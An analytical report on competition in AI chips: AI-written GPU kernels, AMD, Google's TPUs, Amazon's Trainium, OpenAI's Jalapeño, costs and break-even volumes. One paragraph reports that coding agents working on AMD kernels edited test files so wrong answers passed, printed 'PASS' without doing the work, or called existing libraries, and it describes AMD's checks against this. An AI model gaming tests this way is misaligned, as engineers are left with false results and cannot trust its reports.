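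KernelBench measures whether AI can improve on Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips, which is harder than porting requires. PyTorch is fast on an H200 because it calls Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries. On a chip with weaker libraries, a correct and reasonably fast kernel may be a large improvement, or may make it possible to run a model at all. The models were already very good at writing correct kernels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for 97% of the single operations, though its kernels ran at only 0.28 times PyTorch's speed.

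### AI-written kernels on AMD's chips

AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an AI agent that improves kernels in Triton and two of AMD's own languages. Related software runs a complete model, finds the kernels that take the most time, has the agent rewrite them and measures the whole model again. Shan and colleagues report that one such rewrite made a complete model run 21.8% faster on the MI355X. The agent could not get much beyond 10% with another important operation, which multiplies matrices for several experts at once.

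AMD's engineers spent much of their time preventing false results. An early version of their system sometimes timed the original kernel instead of the agent's new one. Agents could also edit the test files so that a wrong answer would pass, or have a program print "PASS" without doing the work. Some kernels just called one of AMD's existing libraries, which was fast, but the engineers learned nothing from it. AMD now removes changes to the tests and checks for the other tricks.

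Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported the largest time saving. According to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026), preparing software for AMD's MI355X used to take Anthropic up to 12 months, and one of its models did it in about three days, writing almost all of the kernels by itself. The three days covered only prompt processing for one model. Generating the answer needs different kernels, and training would need many more, so the two figures don't describe quite the same job. But even if the whole job took twenty times as long, that would be two months.

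Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to take up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips on the strength of an earlier trial. Its co-founder Tom Brown said in Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* that one engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips and told it to get the machine working. This took a weekend, according to Shan and colleagues. Anthropic probably has better tools and engineers for this than nearly any other buyer, but small teams have benefited too. SemiAnalysis has about two and a half engineers working on its benchmark of AI chips. They use agents to get new models running on AMD's and Nvidia's hardware on the day of release, and the agents also find faults in vLLM and suggest fixes. Shan and colleagues think a team of this size could not have done that three to six months earlier.

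Agents have also written software for chips with far fewer users than AMD's. The start-up Infinity used them to build CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in 10 hours, according to 凤凰网科技. In the same article, Xu Bing, the founder of another software start-up, warns that AI-written code still needs checking and tuning. Both take longer on a new chip, because there are fewer existing results to compare with.

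### Nvidia has the same tools

AI can improve CUDA too. Ankit Patel, a vice president at Nvidia, says the company uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely. CUDA-L2 suggests that even Nvidia's best libraries can be improved. Nvidia also knows what a new chip can do years before its rivals' customers see one. Its Blackwell generation introduced NVFP4, a compact number format that lets models run faster with little loss of accuracy. AMD's MI355X cannot use the format directly, and the first AMD chip that can is the MI455X.

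Agents also need chips to test their code on. An engineer who used to need a few machines may now direct dozens of agents that each need some. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's software teams were short of chips in July 2026, and that even after planned additions they would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity of Nvidia's teams. AMD's advantage is that its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an outside agent can read and repair the code. Nvidia's libraries are closed, so outsiders often have to report a fault and wait for a fix.

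Better CUDA code can reduce what a buyer saves by leaving Nvidia, although it does not make leaving more expensive. Suppose AI cuts the cost of porting in the earlier example from $50 million to $5 million, while faster Nvidia software halves the saving to 10%. Switching would then pay for anyone who spends more than about $17 million a year, compared with $83 million before. If Nvidia improved so much that the saving vanished, nobody would switch even if porting were free. Nvidia would keep those customers because its chips produced the cheapest tokens, and it would have to maintain that advantage with each new generation.

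## Google's TPU: a customer that became a rival seller

In 2013, Google began designing its own accelerator, a chip for inference called the tensor processing unit, or TPU. Its engineers had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. Google installed the first TPUs in 2015. It first used them to speed up its search engine, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

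In 2017 Google's engineers reported that the first TPU ran the company's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time. The Nvidia chip in that comparison was an older design without the special circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia added to its chips later that year. Google's second TPU, also from 2017, could train models as well as run them.

### How a TPU differs from a GPU

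The main part of a TPU is its matrix unit, a square grid of circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid, or 65,536 circuits. The chip loads one of the model's weights into each circuit. Inputs then pass along the rows while the running totals pass down the columns, and the finished sums come out at the bottom. At each step the grid takes in only 256 new inputs but performs 65,536 multiplications. This saves a lot of power, because fetching a number from memory uses far more energy than multiplying it.

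A GPU has many smaller matrix units spread among its general-purpose cores, which makes it better at irregular work. A large grid like the first TPU's is wasteful when the tables are small. A 100-by-100 table of weights would occupy only 15% of its circuits.

A GPU has circuits that choose what to work on while the program runs, so it can switch to another task when one is waiting for data from memory. On a TPU, a compiler called XLA plans most of this before the program starts. The TPU therefore needs less control circuitry, and its timing is more predictable, which helps when thousands of chips must finish a step together. Intel's Itanium also relied heavily on its compiler and did badly, but it ran ordinary server programs, which are full of branches that a compiler can't predict. Planning ahead is easier for a neural network, which mostly repeats the same operations in the same order.

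XLA needs the size of each table before it compiles a program. If a size changes, XLA may have to compile the program again, so engineers usually pad inputs to a few standard lengths. When they pad a 600-token prompt to 1,024 tokens, about two fifths of the positions hold nothing useful.

Google joins TPUs into groups called pods using a network it designed. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU released in 2025, can have 9,216 chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Each Ironwood chip connects directly to its nearest neighbours, and optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips and can bypass a block that fails. This layout needs fewer switches than connecting every chip to every other, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several others. In an NVL72, any GPU can reach any other at full speed, which suits models that send tokens among many experts. The eighth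 generation comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference.

### Why Google did not need CUDA

Google controlled every layer that ties other developers to Nvidia. Its researchers wrote their models in its own frameworks, first TensorFlow and later JAX, and its XLA compiler translated the models into TPU instructions. Google therefore had few CUDA kernels to port. Its model designers could choose matrix dimensions that filled the TPU's matrix units, and its chip designers knew years ahead which models they had to support. Search, advertising, YouTube and the Gemini models gave the chips enough work to justify their cost.

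Apple had a similar advantage when it moved the Mac to its own processors, but it still needed Rosetta, a translator for programs that other companies had written for Intel chips. Google didn't need a translator because it started with its own programs.

Epoch AI estimates that Google held roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that TPUs supplied almost 4 million of them (plausible range 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Broadcom shipped about half as much TPU capacity in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but some of the newer chips belong to other companies. Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google in its 2025 figures and plans to revisit this because Broadcom is starting to supply outside customers. TPUs' share of the world's AI computing capacity could therefore rise while Google's own share falls.

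### From cloud rental to direct sales

Google began renting out TPUs through its cloud in 2018, and for years outsiders could use them only that way. Anthropic became the largest known customer. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs, with about a gigawatt of capacity due during 2026. The following April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts from 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* takes the 3.5 gigawatt figure from a Broadcom securities filing, which states that the expansion depends on Anthropic's commercial performance. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's TPU capacity at five gigawatts, possibly by combining the two agreements.

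*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as Google delivers. Google has yet to deliver most of the capacity, because the larger agreement does not start until 2027.

Some of Anthropic's TPUs will be in data centres that Google does not run. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* names the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as arrangers of what appears to be the same financing.

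Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent. The interest is normally 9% a year, and each quarter Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Google has separately agreed to fund Anthropic and can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets.

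Anthropic's orders are good evidence that TPUs can train and run leading models, but weaker evidence that TPUs are cheaper, because a young company short of cash may choose the supplier that offers the most credit.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in April 2026 that it would start selling TPU hardware to selected customers and expected most of the revenue in 2027 (MarketBeat, 2026). By October, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, was calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to the division's growth. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, who start by renting TPUs in its cloud. Customers can now also put complete TPU systems, including the network and software, in their own data centres.

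Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Most of that revenue still came from its ordinary cloud platform. Its backlog of signed contracts had reached $561 billion, and Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of it into revenue within two years (ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026)). A year earlier the backlog was $155 billion. If the current backlog includes all of Anthropic's commitment, Anthropic alone accounts for more than a fifth of it.

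The backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, which will offer TPU systems to its customers. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this customer is a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

Other buyers are at earlier stages. In early 2026 Meta signed a multi-year deal to rent TPUs, according to press reports. On 27 October Oracle said it would offer TPUs in its cloud. A day later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported OpenAI's plan, citing an unnamed person familiar with it who said the final terms were not yet known. Google and OpenAI declined to comment. Even if OpenAI goes ahead, it will probably remain a very large Nvidia customer. Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment by 2030 and might take 16, as 财联社 reported.

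### What TPUs cost compared with Nvidia's chips

Most public cost comparisons are analysts' models or sellers' claims. Ironwood is rated at a peak of 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B200 at 4.5 quadrillion. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays around $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, whereas a B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000. On that estimate, Google pays 30% to 40% as much as a B200 buyer for about the same peak speed, before the costs of power, buildings and networking.

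The gap narrows once these other costs are included. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that running an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less than running one of Nvidia's GB200 chips. An outside customer such as Anthropic would save about 30%, because Google and Broadcom both take a profit. SemiAnalysis modelled these costs but did not time the same AI model on both chips. The 30% saving would disappear if a customer got 30% less useful work from each TPU than from each GB200.

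These estimates also compare TPUs with Blackwell, which Nvidia has since replaced with Vera Rubin. A Morgan Stanley forecast gives a rough idea of prices for the newer systems. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that the bank forecasts TPU system sales of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. The 2027 sales would bring in $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt, at a gross margin of 30%. Nvidia puts its own revenue opportunity at roughly $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin.

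The table applies Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75% to that figure and shows what would happen if Nvidia matched Google's price.

| Per gigawatt | Google's TPU systems | Nvidia's Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin at Google's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $26 billion | $40 billion | $26 billion |
| Gross margin | 30% | 75% | 62% |
| Gross profit | $8 billion | $30 billion | $16 billion |

Nvidia could match Google's price and still earn twice as much per gigawatt as Google, but it would lose almost half of its gross profit. It may not have to cut its price that far. If a gigawatt of Vera Rubin produced 1.5 times as many tokens as a gigawatt of TPUs, the hardware would cost about the same per token at today's prices, and Nvidia's customer would need less power and fewer buildings. The comparison is rough because the two companies' prices may not cover the same equipment.

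Google is still a small seller compared with Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects it to earn $84 billion from TPU systems in all of 2027, which is less than Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter.

Anthropic has probably made the best comparison of Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs, since it runs its own models on both every day. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign each job to a suitable chip. Anthropic doesn't publish its cost per token on each chip, but between May and October 2026 it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia capacity owned by SpaceX, almost exactly as much as its minimum commitment to Google. This suggests that either Nvidia's chips are still worth their price for some of Anthropic's work or Anthropic couldn't get enough other chips.

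### Making PyTorch work on TPUs

Google's software suits its own researchers better than it suits most potential customers, who use PyTorch. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop anywhere and look at an intermediate result. XLA, Google's compiler, works best when it has a long series of operations to plan together.

Google's older solution, PyTorch/XLA, recorded operations without running them and then compiled them in batches. Researchers could use familiar commands, but printing a result or slightly changing the input size could force the program to stop and compile. Programs that ran well on a GPU often ran slowly on a TPU for reasons that were hard to find.

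In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta on a replacement called TorchTPU. Meta created PyTorch and spends heavily on Nvidia's chips, so it has an interest in making alternatives easier to use. Google's engineers described the system in April 2026. TorchTPU runs operations immediately, as PyTorch does on a GPU, and combines neighbouring operations into larger blocks that suit the TPU. Google wanted developers to be able to run an existing program on a TPU by changing only the name of the device.

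TorchTPU should make it much easier to run a model on a TPU, but it does less to make the model fast. A developer who depends on a CUDA kernel still needs a TPU version of it, often written in Pallas, Google's language for kernels. New input sizes can still cause delays while the XLA compiler runs. For inference, Google has adapted vLLM to TPUs, so a company that serves a popular model may not need to write any TPU code. A laboratory that trains unusual models has much more work.

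### Thompson's case that Google threatens Nvidia

Ben Thompson argued in *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* (2025) that Google had become a serious threat to both Nvidia and OpenAI. Google had just released Gemini 3, which led many benchmarks. It had trained the model on TPUs, which showed that a leading model did not need Nvidia's chips. Google was also starting to sell TPUs to other developers. Nvidia had relied on better performance, more flexible chips and CUDA. If TPUs performed about as well, Nvidia would be left with flexibility and CUDA, which matter least to the few customers that buy the most chips and can pay engineers to rewrite their software.

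Thompson thought a company's protection from rivals depended partly on how many customers a rival had to win over. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, each with their own habits, whereas a handful of companies provided about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. He therefore thought OpenAI was better protected than Nvidia, even though OpenAI was losing money and Nvidia was extremely profitable.

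Google's deals since then support his prediction about who would move first. TPUs have spread mainly through a few very large buyers, and most of Nvidia's smaller customers have stayed. But if he is right, Nvidia should eventually have to cut its prices, and a year later its gross margin was still about 75%.

One reason is that Google can't make enough TPUs. TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both companies, and 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an overview of Nvidia's rivals, notes that Nvidia has used its wealth to secure capacity at TSMC. Google has taken similar steps. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* describes an agreement under which Broadcom will supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. But once Google sells a TPU, it can no longer use it for Gemini or rent it out.

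Google also remains one of Nvidia's largest customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $18 billion, and spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips. The two amounts aren't directly comparable because the Nvidia figure includes networking and other equipment. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who thinks a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy Nvidia's chips in large quantities. Google's cloud customers also ask for Nvidia's chips, and Google would probably lose business if it stopped offering them.

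Expanding further will be expensive even for Google. ServerNews reports that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, and that the company expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly report that it has also promised up to $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

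### Buying from a competitor

Google's most important TPU customers also compete with Gemini. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Members of the ACE alliance faced a similar problem when Silicon Graphics agreed to buy MIPS. Nvidia earns nearly all its money from hardware, so it has less reason than Google to hold chips back from OpenAI or Anthropic.

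Google has the opposite worry, that its chips will strengthen its rivals. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst quoted by ServerNews, said Alphabet was earning more from selling AI capacity to competitors than from using it itself. Google might reserve more TPUs for itself if Gemini fell behind or became much more profitable. So far it has chosen to sell, and because it has invested in Anthropic, it gains when Anthropic does well.

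A customer that leaves Nvidia for TPUs also risks becoming locked in to Google. Dozens of cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips, but only Google decides who can sell TPUs. Google's TPU software is less restrictive than CUDA, because JAX and XLA are open source and also run on Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic's contracts probably tie it to Google more tightly than its code does, since it would still owe Google the full $121.3 billion even if it moved a job to another chip in a day.

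Large buyers can reduce this risk by keeping both suppliers, as PC makers did with Intel and AMD. They may benefit even if they install few TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia offered better terms to keep it as a customer. Much of that saving came through Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which does not reduce Nvidia's reported gross margin.

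## Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's own chip: when designing a chip pays

Google had been designing TPUs for more than a decade before it sold them to other companies. Several of Nvidia's other large customers have also tried to design accelerators. Amazon has installed well over a million of its Trainium chips, and OpenAI had samples of its first chip running by mid-2026, but Microsoft and Meta have struggled. As with porting software, only the very largest buyers can spread the cost of designing a chip over enough units to make it worthwhile.

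### How few customers Nvidia depends on

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes chips they designed themselves, so it overstates their importance to Nvidia. Still, hyperscalers provided more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

Nvidia's filings give percentages for its largest customers but don't name them. Fortune (2025) reported that one customer accounted for 23% of revenue and another for 16% in the quarter to July 2025, compared with 14% and 11% for the two customers Nvidia listed a year earlier. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said one direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue. OpenCapital's *Concentration Risk %* lists 21% for the quarter to April 2026, but the same table has an obviously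 wrong figure for the previous quarter.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies. If one manufacturer buys GPUs for three hyperscalers, Nvidia records a single customer. A hyperscaler that buys through several manufacturers may not appear in the figures.

OpenAI is mostly an indirect customer of Nvidia, since it rents Nvidia's chips from cloud companies. Nvidia's annual report says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI. If OpenAI moves work to its own chips, Nvidia would lose orders from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

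### The break-even volume

Suppose a company can buy Nvidia chips for $30,000 each, or spend $1 billion designing its own chip and software and then have each chip made for $15,000. If the two chips do the same amount of work, the company saves $15,000 on each chip it has made instead of buying from Nvidia. It recovers the design cost after about 67,000 chips.

The custom chip will often be slower. Write *F* for the design cost, *p* for the price of the Nvidia chip, *c* for the price of the custom chip and *r* for the share of the Nvidia chip's work that one custom chip can do. The buyer then needs 1/*r* custom chips to replace one from Nvidia, and the number of Nvidia chips it must replace to break even is

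*N* = *F* / (*p* − *c*/*r*).

| Illustrative case | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Nvidia chips replaced at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Equal performance | $15,000 | 67,000 |
| Custom chip does three quarters of the work | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, and every chip also needs $10,000 of power and buildings | $6,667 | 150,000 |
| Equal performance, but Nvidia cuts its price to $20,000 | $5,000 | 200,000 |
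| Custom chip does half the work | none | never |

Delay can easily cause the last case. A chip that would have matched Nvidia's if it had been on time may arrive a year late, when Nvidia is selling a new chip that does twice as much work for the same price. The saving is gone, even though nothing is wrong with the design. The buyer also has to pay for a new design every generation, so breaking even once is not enough.

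### What Broadcom and Marvell take

The incentive to design a chip comes mostly from Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs Nvidia $7,500 to make. At a 50% margin, Nvidia would charge $15,000 for it, the same as the custom chip in the example, and no buyer could save money by designing its own.

Most buyers can't avoid paying someone a margin. They know which calculations their models need, but few can turn a design into a layout a factory can print, and few have tested circuits for moving data on and off a chip at high speed. Broadcom and its smaller American rival Marvell provide both, and also handle packaging, testing and orders to TSMC.

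Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to 2 August. That was more than three times as much as a year earlier and nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue in about the same period. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter. Broadcom's figures include networking chips as well as custom accelerators.

Broadcom does not publish a margin for its AI business, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Between the May and August quarters its revenue rose by $7.4 billion and its adjusted gross profit by $5.1 billion, a gross margin of about 69% on the extra sales. AI chips made up roughly four fifths of those sales, and much of the rest may have been software, which usually has a higher margin. Broadcom's gross margin on AI chips is therefore probably in the 60s, close to the 60% Epoch AI assumes for TPUs. Marvell's company-wide adjusted gross margin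 was also about 60% in 2025.

Custom chips therefore save buyers less than Nvidia's margin suggests. If a chip costs $7,500 to make and the partner earns a 65% margin, the buyer pays about $21,400. The buyer then saves $8,600 per chip instead of $15,000, and the break-even point rises to about 117,000 chips. A buyer can keep more of the saving by doing more of the work itself, as Amazon does through Annapurna Labs.

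### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon announced the first Trainium in 2020, but few outside customers used it. Trainium2 became widely available in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wanted Trainium3 to deliver 40% more performance per dollar than Trainium2, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025).

Amazon's Neuron software includes a compiler and libraries for Trainium. Anthropic's engineers also write their own kernels for the chip and have advised Amazon on its design. Most of Amazon's cloud customers could not do this. Amazon partly avoids the problem with Bedrock, a service that rents out finished AI models. Bedrock customers send text to a model and don't have to port any code, so Amazon can choose the chip. In February 2026 Amazon said Trainium2 ran most of Bedrock's inference.

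Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of Trainium. Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of data centres, for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Trainium2 probably made up around half of Anthropic's total capacity then. If so, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had installed. This shows that a leading laboratory can depend heavily on the chip, but it is weaker evidence of demand from other customers. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

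Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's computing was cheap. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, yet by the end of the year it had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper custom chips may explain part of the gap. But Anthropic may also have received much of its capacity late in the year, and the power figure comes from OpenAI, which described its competitor in a memo to investors.

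Measuring capacity in power also overstates how much computing Trainium2 provides, because the chip does less per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of computing equipment would provide about 75,000 H100-equivalents with Trainium2 and 121,000 with Nvidia's GB200. A company with plenty of electricity may still prefer Trainium2 because it is cheaper, but a company that can't get more electricity would give up more than a third of its possible output by choosing it.

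Another weakness of Trainium is that its matrix units are large grids, like the TPU's. On a grid 128 circuits wide, a table with 130 columns needs two passes, and the second leaves most of the grid idle. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos 2026, SemiAnalysis) points out that chips with large grids may have to process many requests together to stay busy, which is awkward for a service that needs quick answers.

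Amazon has had no trouble finding buyers. In February it said that Trainium2 was fully subscribed and that Trainium and Graviton, its ordinary server processor, together brought in more than $10 billion a year. Belcourt, a website that summarises company results, cites Amazon's first-quarter earnings call for figures of more than $20 billion a year from chips and more than $225 billion in Trainium commitments. Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and customers were already reserving Trainium4. The two revenue figures may not cover the same products, so sales did not necessarily double within months.

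The same summary mentions an Anthropic deal worth more than $100 billion. If the Trainium commitments include it, Anthropic alone accounts for close to half of them. Computing of every kind is also scarce, so the fact that Trainium has sold out is weak evidence that customers prefer it. Amazon (2026) reported that its whole cloud business grew 37% in the second quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters.

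According to Belcourt, Amazon says Trainium will eventually save it tens of billions of dollars a year in investment. This is plausible given Nvidia's prices. Amazon has 1.4 million Trainium2 chips installed, which is several times every break-even volume in the table.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would build 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. The first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference. OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom turned it into a chip that a factory could make and supplied the networking, and Celestica, a manufacturer, helped design the boards and racks.

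OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to tape-out, starting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Either would be very fast. OpenAI used its own models for part of the work and said the models reduced the area of the matrix units by 10%.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives Jalapeño's peak speed as 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 10 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Nvidia's Blackwell. But memory speed matters more when a model generates its answer, and Jalapeño gets nearly four times as much of it from each watt. It can read 15.4 terabytes a second while using 700 watts, whereas Blackwell Ultra reads about 8 terabytes a second and uses 1,400 watts.

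SemiAnalysis watched OpenAI's engineers test Jalapeño on three openly available models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell in almost every setting. It also beat the results Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin is a fairer comparison than Blackwell because it and Jalapeño both use the newest type of memory.

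Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Vera Rubin produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar. But only Vera Rubin was using speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. If Jalapeño gained even half of that, it would be much cheaper to run than Vera Rubin was in July.

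OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis confirmed only some of the runs in person. The tests left out the long, many-step sessions typical of AI agents, which put more strain on the software that stores and moves earlier results. Nvidia's software for Vera Rubin was also still at an early stage.

OpenAI had no existing software for the chip, so its coding model, Codex, wrote many of the kernels. OpenAI had never written kernels for the type of attention DeepSeek uses, and Codex produced working ones without help from the kernel engineers. Shan and colleagues conclude that CUDA may no longer protect Nvidia. That is too strong for the market as a whole, because OpenAI owns its models, its serving software and now the chip. But it supports the view that porting costs no longer keep the largest buyers with Nvidia.

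Manufacturing will take longer. OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output near the end of that year, when Jalapeño will be competing with a newer Nvidia chip. OpenAI's next target is 100 megawatts, or 80,000 chips at about 1.25 kilowatts each, including the host computers. That is enough to pass the simplest break-even in the table but only 1% of the 10 gigawatts planned.

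Financing has also been an obstacle. The newsletter AI Fire reported that Broadcom would finance the first 1.3 gigawatts, at a cost of $18 billion, only if Microsoft agreed to buy 40% of the first batch. Microsoft hesitated because it wanted data centres that could run any chip. By June, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* described Microsoft as the expected buyer of that 40%. OpenAI is the only obvious customer for a data centre full of Jalapeño chips, whereas a cloud company can rent Nvidia GPUs to almost anyone if the first customer leaves.

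OpenAI still needs Nvidia, especially for training, as it acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It is working on a second generation of the chip and considering later generations for training. It has no plans to sell Jalapeño because it expects to use every chip it can get.

The chip could still lower what OpenAI pays Nvidia. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, explains in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that keeping a credible choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". IBM reasoned in much the same way when it asked Intel for a second source. But OpenAI designed the alternative itself, so Nvidia can't end the arrangement by withdrawing a licence.

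### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft and Meta had the money, the engineers and enough demand, and both began designing chips before OpenAI did. Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in 2023 but used it little. In 2025 the press reported that its successor was at least six months late because of design changes and staff departures. Microsoft released that chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, more than a year after Nvidia launched Blackwell.

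Meta cancelled an early inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small trial and then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. It later had more success with MTIA, a family of chips that first ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Those systems changed less than language models, so the designers had more stable requirements to work to. Meta has continued to rely mainly on Nvidia for its leading AI models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent Google's TPUs as well.

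Shan and colleagues cite the two programmes as evidence that avoiding Nvidia's margin is not enough to make a chip worthwhile. Designers have to guess what models will look like two or three years later, and each change they make to keep up with the models adds delay. OpenAI may have done better partly because its chip designers worked closely with the people building its models. It also started later, when the basic design of language models was more settled and AI could do some of the engineering.

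### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their orders

OpenAI and Anthropic have both ordered far more computing capacity than they use, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and Air Street Press's count of disclosed contracts in mid-2026.

| | In use, end of 2025 | Contracted, Nvidia | Contracted, other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 10 GW | 16 GW |
| Anthropic | about 1.4 GW | 1 GW | 5 GW |

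OpenAI's 16 gigawatts consist of 10 gigawatts with Broadcom and an order for 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Nvidia was still tied with Broadcom as OpenAI's largest supplier under contract, and it provided almost all the chips OpenAI was using. Anthropic's figure for other chips is too low because the company has not disclosed the gigawatts for all of its Trainium and TPU agreements.

Both companies' orders have changed since then. If nothing else changed, the 12 to 16 gigawatts that Huang expected OpenAI to take would raise Nvidia's share of OpenAI's contracts from 38% to between 43% and 50%. Anthropic added up to 2 gigawatts from AMD in July, and Axios reported in August that Anthropic was looking into designing its own chip.

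Anthropic was the laboratory that relied least on Nvidia, but it has been buying more Nvidia chips, and its agreement with SpaceX also adds Nvidia capacity. OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged perhaps 1.25 gigawatts. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. At that rate, the SpaceX agreement's maximum of $120.5 billion would rent 3 gigawatts for about three years. The conversion is rough, but Anthropic's Nvidia capacity under contract is now probably well above the 1 gigawatt in the table.

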